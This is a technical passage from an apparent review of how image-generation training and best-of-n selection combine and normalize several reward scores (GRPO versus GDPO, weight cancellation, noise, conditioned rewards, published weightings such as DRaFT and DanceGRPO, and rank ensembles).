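| Z-score, dataset statistics | 1.53 | 1.00 | 1.47 | −0.93 | A, C, B, D |
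| Group mean, batch standard deviation | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.70 | −1.70 | A, C, B, D |
| Z-score, group statistics | 0.71 | −0.55 | 1.94 | −2.11 | C, A, B, D |
| Softmax, HPSv2 as a cosine | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.29 | A, B, C, D |
| Softmax, HPSv2 times 100 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.12 | 0.08 | C, A, B, D |
| Ranks | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 | A, C, B, D |
| Win rates within each score | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 | A, C, B, D |

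### Adding before or after normalizing

GRPO adds the weighted scores and then normalizes the total, $S_i$ for image $i$, within the group.

GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization), which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, introduced in January 2026, reverses the order. It normalizes each reward within the group, adds the results with their weights, and then normalizes the sums over the whole batch:

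$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}.$$

The last step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two outputs for one prompt and two pass-or-fail rewards. In the first case, (0,1), the first output earns neither reward and the second earns one. In the second case, (0,2), the second output earns both. GRPO gives the outputs advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases. GDPO gives the same advantages for (0,1), where the outputs differ on only one reward. For (0,2) they differ on both, so each reward contributes −0.71 and 0.71, and the advantages are −1.41 and 1.41. These figures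 use the sample standard deviation. The batch step divides the advantages in both cases by the same number, so those for (0,2) remain twice as large.

A group of two is an extreme case because dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes. Subtracting the mean without dividing also separates the two cases, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. In Liu and colleagues' example with three outputs, one reward is (1,1,0) and the other is (0,0,1), so every output has a total of 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also zero, not nonzero as they expect, because the second reward is 1 minus the first and its z-scores therefore cancel those of the first.

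Exact ties between totals are rare with continuous image scores, so the more important difference between GDPO and GRPO is how they treat groups where the scorers agree or conflict. If two z-scores with equal weights have a correlation of $\rho$ within a group, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$, which is 2 when they agree completely, 1.41 when they are uncorrelated and 0.63 at a correlation of −0.8. GDPO divides all groups in the batch by one number, so the groups where faithfulness and aesthetics conflict most have the least influence. GRPO scales every group back to a standard deviation of 1. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that opposing rewards can push GRPO's shared denominator toward zero and turn noise into large advantages.

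The batch step can also enlarge advantages. Wang, Chen and colleagues show that with a single reward that varies within only $M$ of $B$ groups, the advantages in those $M$ groups are $\sqrt{B/M}$ times those of GRPO. If the reward is constant within half the groups, the advantages in the other half are 1.41 times as large.

Normalizing rewards before summing them predates GDPO. *DanceGRPO* (2025) combined advantages instead of raw rewards in image training because the reward models had different scales. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) summed group z-scores without a batch step and proved that changing a reward's unit or zero point cannot alter the order of the outputs. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) and *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) also normalized rewards separately in image training. In at least one popular library for training language models, the default is to sum the weighted rewards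 first, and GDPO's order is an option (Hugging Face, *GRPO Trainer*).

Liu and colleagues experimented only on language tasks, namely calling software tools, mathematics and programming. On tool calling with a small model, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and the rate of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. The model trained using GRPO without the division never learned the format. In another language experiment, *Two is better than one* (2026) changed only the order of the operations and also got better results by normalizing first. An independent comparison by Hu and colleagues, who trained programming models of four sizes, was less favourable to GDPO. GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 points of each other at three sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest.

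Hu and colleagues' own method, CorrGRPO, keeps the raw total in the numerator but replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations:

$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \operatorname{mean}(S)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}} + \epsilon}.$$

This changes how strongly each group updates the model, but not the balance between scores. In the paper's example with one dominant reward, every advantage is about 1.7 times as large as GRPO's, but the dominant reward still accounts for the same share of each difference. With a single scorer the denominator is 1, so the size of the advantages again depends on the score's unit.

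### When a weight cancels

Adding first can make a weight irrelevant. Suppose score 1 varies within a group and every other score is constant. The constants disappear when GRPO subtracts the mean, and

$$A_i = \frac{w_1\,(r_{1,i}-\bar r_1)}{w_1\,\sigma_1} = \frac{r_{1,i}-\bar r_1}{\sigma_1}.$$

When the weighted sum is converted to z-scores within a group of images, a reward's weight cancels if no other reward varies in that group. This is most likely when a developer combines a pass-or-fail check with a continuous score. Suppose a check on the number of objects has a weight of 1 and an aesthetic score has a weight of 0.01. If all four images in a group fail the check and their aesthetic scores are 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if aesthetics were the only goal. Training then pushes at full strength toward the most attractive image, even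 though all four are wrong. In groups where some images pass and others fail, the same weight makes aesthetics almost negligible.

Wang tested this on language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Agents earned 10 for success, 0 for failure, and a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the prediction reward could supply most of the remaining variation. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the prediction reward. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in all three cases, with no trend, and every run ended with a success rate of 1% or less. Advantages could get this large because the software normalized over up to 200 individual steps rather than four whole attempts. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of agents trained without the prediction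 reward.

Under GDPO, if only one score varies within a group, it contributes $w_1$ times its z-score, which the batch step then normalizes together with the other groups' sums. A weight of 0.01 therefore keeps the group's effect on the update small, as long as the heavily weighted scores vary in other groups in the batch. If those scores don't vary in any group, the batch step cancels the weight.

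### When noise grows to full size

Normalizing first creates a different problem, which affects scores that barely vary. Suppose the differences in a score within a group consist of real differences in quality, with standard deviation $\sigma_q$, and unrelated noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. The scorer may give the same image the same number every time. Noise here means that the number also responds to things like a slightly darker background. In a raw sum, the noise contributes $w\sigma_e$. After per-reward normalization it contributes

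$$\frac{w\,\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}},$$

which approaches $w$ as the real differences disappear. Suppose HPSv2's noise is 0.002. If the real differences in a group have a standard deviation of 0.020, noise makes up 1% of the variance. If they shrink to 0.001, it makes up 80%, but normalization still gives the score its full weight. In a raw sum, the score would have faded away.

The same thing happens to a single score under GRPO. Wang, Li and colleagues show that the gradient is proportional to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation, and call the result an illusory advantage. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the variance of a prompt's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound. Dividing by the standard deviation does damage by giving unreliable scores and groups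 as much influence as reliable ones. It doesn't make any one score less reliable, because it multiplies signal and noise equally.

Ranks do not prevent this, because they spread near-identical images across the full range. Win rates do not prevent it by themselves either. Wang, Li and colleagues say win rates avoid the illusory advantage by amplifying the variance within a group. But their method also divides the win rates by their standard deviation, so four images in a consistent order get the same advantages whether their differences are large or tiny. Win rates help only if the pairwise model is more accurate than the scores on close images, which is plausible but would not be a result of the normalization.

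Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as in $r/(\sigma+\epsilon)$. If a score is exactly constant, the numerator is zero and the score contributes nothing to the sum. Otherwise, the constant multiplies the score's stated weight by $\sigma/(\sigma+\epsilon)$. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* says the constant also stabilizes a nearly constant reward, but this is true only when $\sigma$ is about as small as $\epsilon$ or smaller. Olaleye and colleagues use $\epsilon = 0.0001$, and Wang's software uses 0.000001.

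| Spread within the group | Share of the weight left, $\epsilon$ = 0.0001 | Share of the weight left, $\epsilon$ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.5% | about 100% |
| 0.001 | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 50.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.00001 | 9.1% | 90.9% |

In the HPSv2 example with 80% noise, the spread is about 0.002, and neither constant has much effect. The protection also depends on the scorer's unit, since multiplying HPSv2 scores by 100 makes the same constant 100 times smaller relative to the spread. A developer could choose a larger constant for each scorer, close to the size of its noise. With a constant of 0.005, HPSv2 would keep 80% of its weight at a spread of 0.02 and 17% at 0.001. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation has a similar effect, because one group with a small spread hardly changes it.

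### Equal spread is a value judgment

Ichihara and colleagues prove that if $K$ rewards are uncorrelated and equally weighted, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the sum of their z-scores, whatever their original units. They present this as removing the need to tune the scales by hand. Z-scoring does keep arbitrary units from affecting the sum, but it then treats one standard deviation of any reward as equal in value to one standard deviation of any other, and someone still has to decide whether that is right.

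The relative weight of the rewards also changes from prompt to prompt. Olaleye and colleagues show that GDPO in effect gives each raw reward a weight of $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$, where $\sigma_k(x)$ is its standard deviation among the outputs for prompt $x$. Suppose ImageReward and HPSv2 have equal $w_k$. If their standard deviations are 1.0 and 0.01 for one prompt, a point of ImageReward adds as much to the sum as 0.01 points of HPSv2. If they are 0.5 and 0.03 for another, it adds as much as 0.06 points. They note that this hardly matters for pass-or-fail rewards in groups of four, where the standard deviation is always 0.50 or 0.58 unless it is zero. Most image scores are continuous, so their standard deviations aren't limited to a few values.

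When a prompt is so easy that every image shows the right objects, the remaining differences in faithfulness may be trivial. If both scores are rescaled to equal spread within each prompt's images, those differences still supply half the variance of the sum, given equal weights and no correlation. For a hard prompt, the same rescaling may make leaving out the main object count no more than a moderate difference in lighting. A developer who cares most about serious omissions would want faithfulness to matter more for the hard prompt than for the easy one, and equal spread prevents this.

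Whether equal influence helps therefore depends on the goals. Ichihara and colleagues trained a model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the readability score had the larger spread and rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model left the text in English and got a near-perfect readability score. With separate normalization, the two scores ended at 0.69 and 0.66. A language model judge preferred these translations to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO's translations.

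*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of language-model training, reports the opposite result. It says a GDPO run with five rewards failed because normalizing each reward diluted the one for correctness. This is plausible because five uncorrelated rewards with equal weights and spreads each contribute 20% of the sum's variance. The account recommends making the secondary rewards conditional on correctness rather than normalizing them alongside it. However, it is a summary of run logs and does not isolate dilution from other causes.

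### Easy rewards and conditioning

Even after normalization, a reward's weight doesn't determine how much its goal will improve. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Length was much easier to control. With both GRPO and GDPO, their smallest model reached almost the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped at first.

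In a larger model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. The smaller reductions probably had little effect because they slow the model's progress on the easy goal but still push it in the same direction, so it reaches the ceiling a little later.

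Their remedy is to condition the easy reward on the hard one. If $r_l$ is the reward that should come first and $t$ a threshold, the other reward becomes

$$\tilde r_k = r_k\,\mathbf{1}(r_l \ge t).$$

The second factor is 1 when $r_l$ reaches the threshold and 0 when it falls short, so the model received the length reward only for correct answers. With this change, accuracy on AIME under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The original model had an accuracy of 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were overlong. Changing the weight of the conditioned reward also had a more predictable effect than changing the weight of the unconditioned one.

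For images, a developer could count aesthetics only when an image passes a faithfulness check. In the earlier example of three images, no weights could put the balanced one first. With a faithfulness threshold of 0.40, which the balanced image barely passes, the beautiful but wrong image loses its aesthetic score. If the two weights add up to 1, the balanced image then ranks first whenever the weight on faithfulness is below about 0.44.

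ImageReward scores can be negative, however, so if failing images get a zero, an image that passes the check and scores −1 would get less from this term than one that fails. The value for failing images has to be lower than any score a passing image can get.

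## The weights that published systems have used

Developers have published weighted sums for image generation since at least 2022. The weights within one sum can differ by a factor of 200, but this ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the spreads or gradients of the scores.

### Promptist

Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, left the image generator alone and trained Promptist, a small language model that rewrites the user's prompt. Promptist first learned to imitate prompts by experienced users. Reinforcement learning then rewarded rewrites that led to more attractive images without losing the user's meaning. The reward was

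$$R = (\bar a_{\text{new}} - \bar a_{\text{old}}) + \min(20c - 5.6,\; 0).$$

Here $\bar a_{\text{new}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{old}}$ are the average LAION aesthetic scores of images from the rewritten and the original prompt, and $c$ is the CLIP cosine similarity between a new image and the original prompt. Hao and colleagues averaged the second term over the new images. They also subtracted a penalty for moving far from the model they had first trained by imitation.

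The second term reaches zero at a cosine of 0.28, so higher relevance adds nothing. Below 0.28, a drop of 0.05 lowers the reward as much as losing one aesthetic point. Hao and colleagues fitted this form to the approximate range of CLIP scores. If the cosines for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.01, as Lin and colleagues found with a later generator, that spread is equivalent to 0.2 aesthetic points with the factor of 20 and 0.01 without it.

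With this reward, a higher aesthetic score can still make up for a poor match to the prompt, unlike with a reward that counts aesthetics only above a faithfulness threshold. For example, an image with a cosine of 0.18 loses 2 points, and an aesthetic gain of 2 points cancels the loss.

The table gives results on DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. The last three columns apply the reward formula to the reported averages.

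| Prompts | Aesthetic score | CLIP cosine | Aesthetic gain | Relevance term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own | 5.47 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineered by people | 5.87 | 0.26 | 0.40 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Promptist after imitation only | 6.15 | 0.25 | 0.68 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Promptist after reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 0.26 | 0.79 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

These sums are rough, because the cosines have only two decimals and the formula applies to single images rather than averages. Hao and colleagues report that the actual reward improved by 0.29 after imitation and by 0.36 after reinforcement learning. By either calculation, lower relevance cancelled about half of the final model's aesthetic gain. Hao and colleagues consider a cosine of around 0.26 relevant enough, although their reward penalizes anything below 0.28.

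Hao and colleagues balanced faithfulness and aesthetics partly through a length limit that was separate from the reward. Very long rewrites sometimes produced attractive but misleading images, so the researchers drew a random limit between 15 and 75 tokens at each training step.

### DRaFT and PRDP

Clark and colleagues call their backpropagation method DRaFT. For their largest run, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on

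$$R = 10\,s_{\text{PickScore}} + 2\,s_{\text{HPSv2}} + 0.05\,s_{\text{aesthetic}}.$$

They say the weights vary widely because the gradients of the three scores differ greatly in length, and that they picked these values by sample quality after trying a few settings. Gradient length matters here because DRaFT differentiates the scorers. If the weights made all three weighted gradients equally long, the raw aesthetic gradient would be 200 times as long as PickScore's, and HPSv2's would be five times as long as PickScore's. The weighted gradients may not be equally long, though, because the weights were chosen by sample quality.

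The trained model almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the original model followed it less than half the time. The trained model also sometimes added detail when the prompt called for a simpler style.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, reused the three weights in a different kind of algorithm. PRDP generates several images per prompt and trains the model to predict the difference in total reward between each pair. Clark and colleagues had chosen the weights with gradients in mind, but PRDP never differentiates the scorers, so each scorer's influence depended on its weight and the spread of its scores.

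Deng and colleagues report the average total (2.888), PickScore and HPSv2 score for Stable Diffusion 1.4, without further training, on 500 prompts from the Pick-a-Pic test set. The aesthetic part follows by subtraction. They don't report standard deviations, so the ones in the table are invented for illustration. The variance shares are calculated from these invented values and assume that the scores are uncorrelated.

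| Scorer | Average | Weight | Part of the total | Share of the total | Assumed standard deviation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore without $T$ | 0.2082 | 10 | 2.082 | 72% | 0.005 | 62% |
| HPSv2 as a cosine | 0.2665 | 2 | 0.533 | 18% | 0.015 | 22% |
| Aesthetic predictor | about 5.5 | 0.05 | 0.273 | 9% | 0.5 | 16% |

If the aesthetic score had a standard deviation of 1.0 instead, it and PickScore would each supply 42% of the variance. The aesthetic score would still make up 9% of the total. Shares of the total don't affect training, because constants cancel when PRDP compares two images.

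PRDP also penalizes the model, with strength $\beta$, for producing outputs that differ from the original model's. The ratio of a score's weight to $\beta$ sets how much the score influences training relative to this penalty. Deng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.000003 when they trained on PickScore or HPSv2 alone at large scale, and to 0.00003 for the weighted sum. Relative to the penalty, PickScore, with its weight of 10, therefore had the same influence in the sum as on its own, while HPSv2 had a fifth as much as on its own.

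In small runs on the aesthetic score alone, Deng and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of 0.1 gave similar images for every prompt, while a $\beta$ of 10 improved aesthetics and preserved the match with the prompt. In the weighted sum, the ratio of the aesthetic weight to $\beta$ is about 17,000 times that of the successful run. The penalty can hardly have limited the aesthetic score's influence there, so the other two scores and the length of training probably did.

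Training on the sum raised the total from 2.888 to 3.208 on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, and by 0.23 to 0.39 on four other sets of prompts. These totals don't show which scores improved, and the aesthetic score could have gone up or down. In the single-reward runs, PickScore gained 0.0262 and HPSv2 gained 0.0385 on the Pick-a-Pic prompts. With the weights applied, those gains would add 0.339 to the total, more than the 0.320 the combined run gained.

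Clark and colleagues also tried combining rewards after training. They trained a separate adapter, a small set of matrices added to the frozen model, for PickScore and for HPSv2. They then added the two adapters with adjustable coefficients:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{PickScore}} + \beta\,\theta_{\text{HPSv2}}.$$

The resulting images blended the two styles, and changing the coefficients required no further training. The scorers' units probably matter little here, because the optimizer, Adam, takes steps of nearly the same size whatever the overall scale of the gradient. Multiplying a score by 100 would barely change the adapter trained on it. The coefficients still have no natural unit, because an adapter's effect depends on how long it was trained. Clark and colleagues show example images, which are weaker evidence than scores or votes would be.

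### DanceGRPO

*DanceGRPO* pairs HPSv2.1 with CLIPScore. Models trained on HPSv2.1 alone tended to make unnatural, "oily" images, and adding CLIPScore kept the images more realistic. *DanceGRPO* converts each reward to a z-score separately and adds the z-scores without coefficients, which amounts to weighting them equally.

The table shows the effect of the second score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on FLUX, a newer flow model. The GenEval benchmark uses an object detector to check whether an image has the objects, counts, colours and positions given in the prompt.

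| Generator | Rewards in training | HPSv2.1 | CLIPScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | none | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.421 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPSv2.1 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.521 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | both | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.522 |
| FLUX | none | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| FLUX | HPSv2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| FLUX | both | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Training FLUX on HPSv2.1 alone made its images match their prompts less well. Adding CLIPScore reversed that loss but reduced the gain in HPSv2.1 by 43%. HPSv2.1 alone raised all three scores for the older model, which had more room to improve.

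Stable Diffusion 1.4 reached a CLIPScore of 0.421 when trained on CLIPScore alone. The combined run, which weighted the two rewards equally, achieved 76% of the HPSv2.1 gain from training on HPSv2.1 alone, but only 55% of the CLIPScore gain from training on CLIPScore alone. These results support adding CLIPScore to HPSv2.1, but they don't test the effect of using z-scores, because none of the runs adds the raw scores or changes the weights.

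*AdaGRPO* (2026) continues this pairing, combining CLIP with HPSv3 and again using CLIP to keep images close to the prompt. Normalization matters more with HPSv3 because its scores vary far more widely than CLIP cosines and would probably dominate an equally weighted sum of raw scores.

### DiffusionNFT and hidden divisors

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, used several reward models to improve Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their algorithm needs a reward between 0 and 1, so they convert the raw reward $R$ of each image:

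$$r = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{R - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{Z},\, -1,\, 1\right).$$

The mean covers the images for one prompt, and clip replaces values outside −1 to 1 with the nearest limit. Zheng and colleagues suggest the standard deviation of rewards over all prompts as one choice for $Z$. Dividing by $Z$, like GRPO's division, does not change the balance between the terms of a weighted sum, but a global $Z$ keeps small differences within a group small.

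The clipping gives a reward of 1 to every image whose summed score exceeds its group's mean by more than $Z$. If a widely varying score has already taken an image past that limit, better results on the other scores don't change its reward.

According to *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), the original DiffusionNFT implementation trains in several stages. For its own comparisons, that paper replaced the stages with a single sum of PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1, plus a reward for legible text in some runs. It normalized all the rewards and weighted them equally. If "normalized" means divided by fixed constants rather than converted to z-scores, the rewards' spreads may still differ widely.

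Such constants may appear only in the scorer's code, where they act as additional weights. *ReCAST* defines CLIPScore and HPSv2 as plain cosines, but its lowest PickScore, 0.77, fits neither the plain cosine nor the cosine multiplied by $T$. Dividing the score with $T$ by 26 would explain it, since a score of 20 would become 0.77. A stated weight of 1 would then equal a weight of about 3.8 on PickScore's cosine. A developer who copied the stated weights but used the plain cosine would cut PickScore's influence by almost three quarters, and one who used the score with $T$ would multiply it by 26.

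Rewards that check for specific content create a larger imbalance. *ReCAST* uses the fraction of a prompt's requirements that GenEval's detector confirms. If this fraction has a standard deviation of 0.25 within a group, and three CLIP-type scores each have a standard deviation of 0.01, the GenEval reward supplies 99.5% of the variance of the weighted sum, assuming equal weights and no correlation. Training in stages changes which rewards are used at a given time, but it doesn't correct an imbalance between rewards in the same stage.

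### Production models in 2026

Companies that release image models have become fairly open about which rewards they use, but less open about the weights. In *JoyAI-Image*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a model from the Chinese retailer JD. For generating images from text, they combine an aesthetic reward model with one that scores how well the image matches the text. They don't name either reward model or give the weights. Their formula for the advantage normalizes a single total reward, so if that total is a raw sum, the balance between the two rewards also depends on the spread of each one's scores, which they don't report.

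Song and colleagues give more detail about the version that edits existing images. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model that can process images, judges whether the edit follows the instruction and whether the rest of the image stays consistent, and HPSv3 measures naturalness. They compute a separate advantage for each reward and combine the advantages in a weighted sum, but they don't disclose the weights.

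They also abandoned a simple linear mix of instruction following and consistency, because the model could exploit it by leaving the image untouched, which is perfectly consistent. In their replacement, a low score for following the instruction keeps the reward low however consistent the image is. After this training, the model's score for carrying out English instructions on GEdit, an editing benchmark, rose from 8.566 to 8.829, while its visual quality score rose only from 8.114 to 8.120.

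*Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, 2026) lists four rewards for an open-weights model from Krea: general aesthetics, prompt following, text rendering, and freedom from structural defects. Aesthetics is the main reward, but the report gives no weights. Krea added the fourth reward to counter reward hacking. Training on aesthetics and prompt following alone could produce images that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. General-purpose judges often missed these defects, so Krea trained a scorer to detect them.

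Krea also drops or deprioritizes prompts whose images show little variation in reward. This can change the effective weights even if the assigned weights stay the same, because the remaining prompts tend to be those where the most variable scores differ between images. At an earlier stage, Krea merged separately trained models, much as Clark and colleagues mixed adapters, and found that merging helped less later in the pipeline as the improvements began to conflict.

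Krea uses GDPO for its prompt expander, a language model with a similar job to Promptist's. The sum includes rewards for image quality and for faithfulness to the user's request. Safety and constraint checks rarely fire, so they act as gates on the whole reward instead. Another term rewards variety among the images for a prompt. When Krea gradually lowered this term's weight, the images quickly became alike once the weight was too small, so it kept the term active throughout.

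### How far recipes count as evidence

| Recipe | Weights | Stated basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Promptist | 1 for aesthetics, 20 for CLIP below 0.28 | approximate range of CLIP scores |
| DRaFT | 10, 2 and 0.05 | gradient lengths, then sample quality in a few trials |
| PRDP | 10, 2 and 0.05 | taken from DRaFT |
| DanceGRPO | equal, after z-scores | scores have different scales |
| JoyAI-Image | not published | none |
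| Krea 2 | not published | none |

A published recipe is good evidence that its weights worked with a particular generator, algorithm and set of scorer units, but not that they were the best available. Clark and colleagues mention trying other settings but don't say which ones or give their results, and developers seldom publish weights that failed. Two papers use the weights 10, 2 and 0.05, but Deng and colleagues adopted them rather than arriving at them independently, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

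Comparing published recipes does not show the effect of the weights, because the recipes differ in almost everything else too. DRaFT used hand-set coefficients and DanceGRPO used z-scores, but DanceGRPO also used reinforcement learning instead of backpropagation, and two scorers instead of three. Krea's account of its variety reward is more informative because it describes what happened when one weight changed during development, though it gives no measurements.

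## Selecting images with mixed scores, without training

Selection can isolate the effect of a scoring rule, which a comparison of published recipes cannot do. If a developer generates 100 images for a prompt and picks the top-scoring one under each of several rules, the generator and the candidates stay the same, so any difference between the picks comes from the rule. Kim and colleagues use best-of-$n$ to study scorers separately from fine-tuning.

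The comparison needs a metric that wasn't used for selection, because a rule that picks images by ImageReward will naturally do well on ImageReward. In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) selected images with one scorer and evaluated them with either the same scorer or a different one. Gains were largest when the scorer was the same, at 270% for ImageReward and 40% for HPSv3. The two percentages aren't comparable, since ImageReward's zero is arbitrary and a low starting value inflates any percentage. Selecting with general-purpose vision-language models gave smaller gains of 6% to 14%, but on every metric.

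### Ranks and pairwise comparisons

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, combined the LAION aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore and ImageReward. Because the three scales differ substantially, they ranked the candidates on each score and kept the image with the best unweighted average rank. They tested this "verifier ensemble" with FLUX.1-dev on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, with 96 candidates per prompt. As a neutral judge, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash rated each chosen image from 0 to 100 on accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance. The last column averages the five ratings.

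| Picked by | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average of the three ranks | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

The ensemble comes second on each score and first with Gemini. It achieves 46% of the aesthetic gain from picking by the aesthetic score alone, and the equivalent figures are 55% for CLIPScore and 72% for ImageReward. If the three scores were uncorrelated and had equal influence, each would reach about 58%. ImageReward exceeds that because it overlaps with CLIPScore, and picking by CLIPScore alone raises ImageReward by 0.25. The aesthetic score falls short because it conflicts with CLIPScore, so picking by either one lowers the other.

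The table also allows a rough estimate of how much each scorer would have contributed to a raw sum. If scores are about normally distributed, the best of 96 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the gains from single scorers (0.59, 0.11 and 0.61) are proportional to the spread of their scores within a prompt. CLIPScore would then account for less than 2% of the variance in an equally weighted raw sum, ignoring correlations. Ma, Tong and colleagues mainly compare the ensemble with single scorers rather than with a raw sum or z-scores, so their results support combining scorers more strongly than they support using ranks to do it.

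Gemini scored the ensemble only 1.1 points above ImageReward, but the ensemble also led under two other search methods, by 1.0 and 0.5 points. Gemini's scoring probably favored the ensemble, because only one of its five ratings directly concerns accuracy to the prompt, and images that are good in several ways therefore score higher.

The order changes on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that mostly checks whether colours, shapes, positions and other details match the prompt. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) repeated the experiment in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, using the same three scorers and a later version of the benchmark. They generated the images with Infinity-2B, which builds an image at 13 successive resolutions.

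| Category | FLUX, no selection | FLUX, ImageReward | FLUX, three ranks | Infinity, no selection | Infinity, ImageReward | Infinity, three ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.769 | 0.830 | 0.820 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Shape | 0.519 | 0.627 | 0.596 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Texture | 0.629 | 0.736 | 0.720 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Spatial relations | 0.243 | 0.315 | 0.304 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
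| Number of objects | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.662 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Complex prompts | 0.360 | 0.381 | 0.375 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

With FLUX, ImageReward alone beats the ensemble in all six categories. Ma, Tong and colleagues attribute this to the aesthetic score, and picking by that score alone lowered the results in five of the six. Using ranks prevents a score from dominating because of its scale, but an unhelpful score still gets a third of the weight. Part of ImageReward's lead on colour, shape and texture may come from the benchmark, which scores these with a relative of BLIP, the model ImageReward is built on. That wouldn't explain its lead on spatial relations, which the benchmark scores with an object detector.

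On Infinity, the ensemble scored higher on spatial relations, 0.29 to 0.27. But LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge prompt faithfulness, scored 0.36 on its own. For this task, using a more capable scorer helped much more than combining three weaker ones.

Fixed raw weights would not carry over between generators, as the results for Infinity show. Riise and colleagues drew 390 candidates for each DrawBench prompt, and the single-scorer gains were 1.13 for aesthetics, 0.09 for CLIPScore and 0.58 for ImageReward. By the same rough calculation as for FLUX, aesthetics would supply 79% of the variance of an equally weighted raw sum, compared with 48% for FLUX. Small differences in these experiments call for caution, because the ensemble's average ImageReward should rise steadily with more candidates but did not. It was 1.21 with 54 candidates, 1.16 with 195 and 1.28 with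 390.

When scorers have equal votes, choosing the scorers also sets the weights. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Gao, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) combines eight scorers by rank, and only the aesthetic predictor judges looks without the prompt. Looks therefore have one explicit vote in eight, compared with one in three for Ma, Tong and colleagues, although preference scorers such as PickScore and HPSv2 also give looks some weight. The eight-scorer ensemble usually came second on individual metrics and had the best average rank across them, but the test favours it because most of the metrics are scores it uses. The three-scorer version has become something of a convention. *Tuning Real-World Image Restoration at Inference* (2026) applies the same unweighted average of ranks to repairing damaged photographs.

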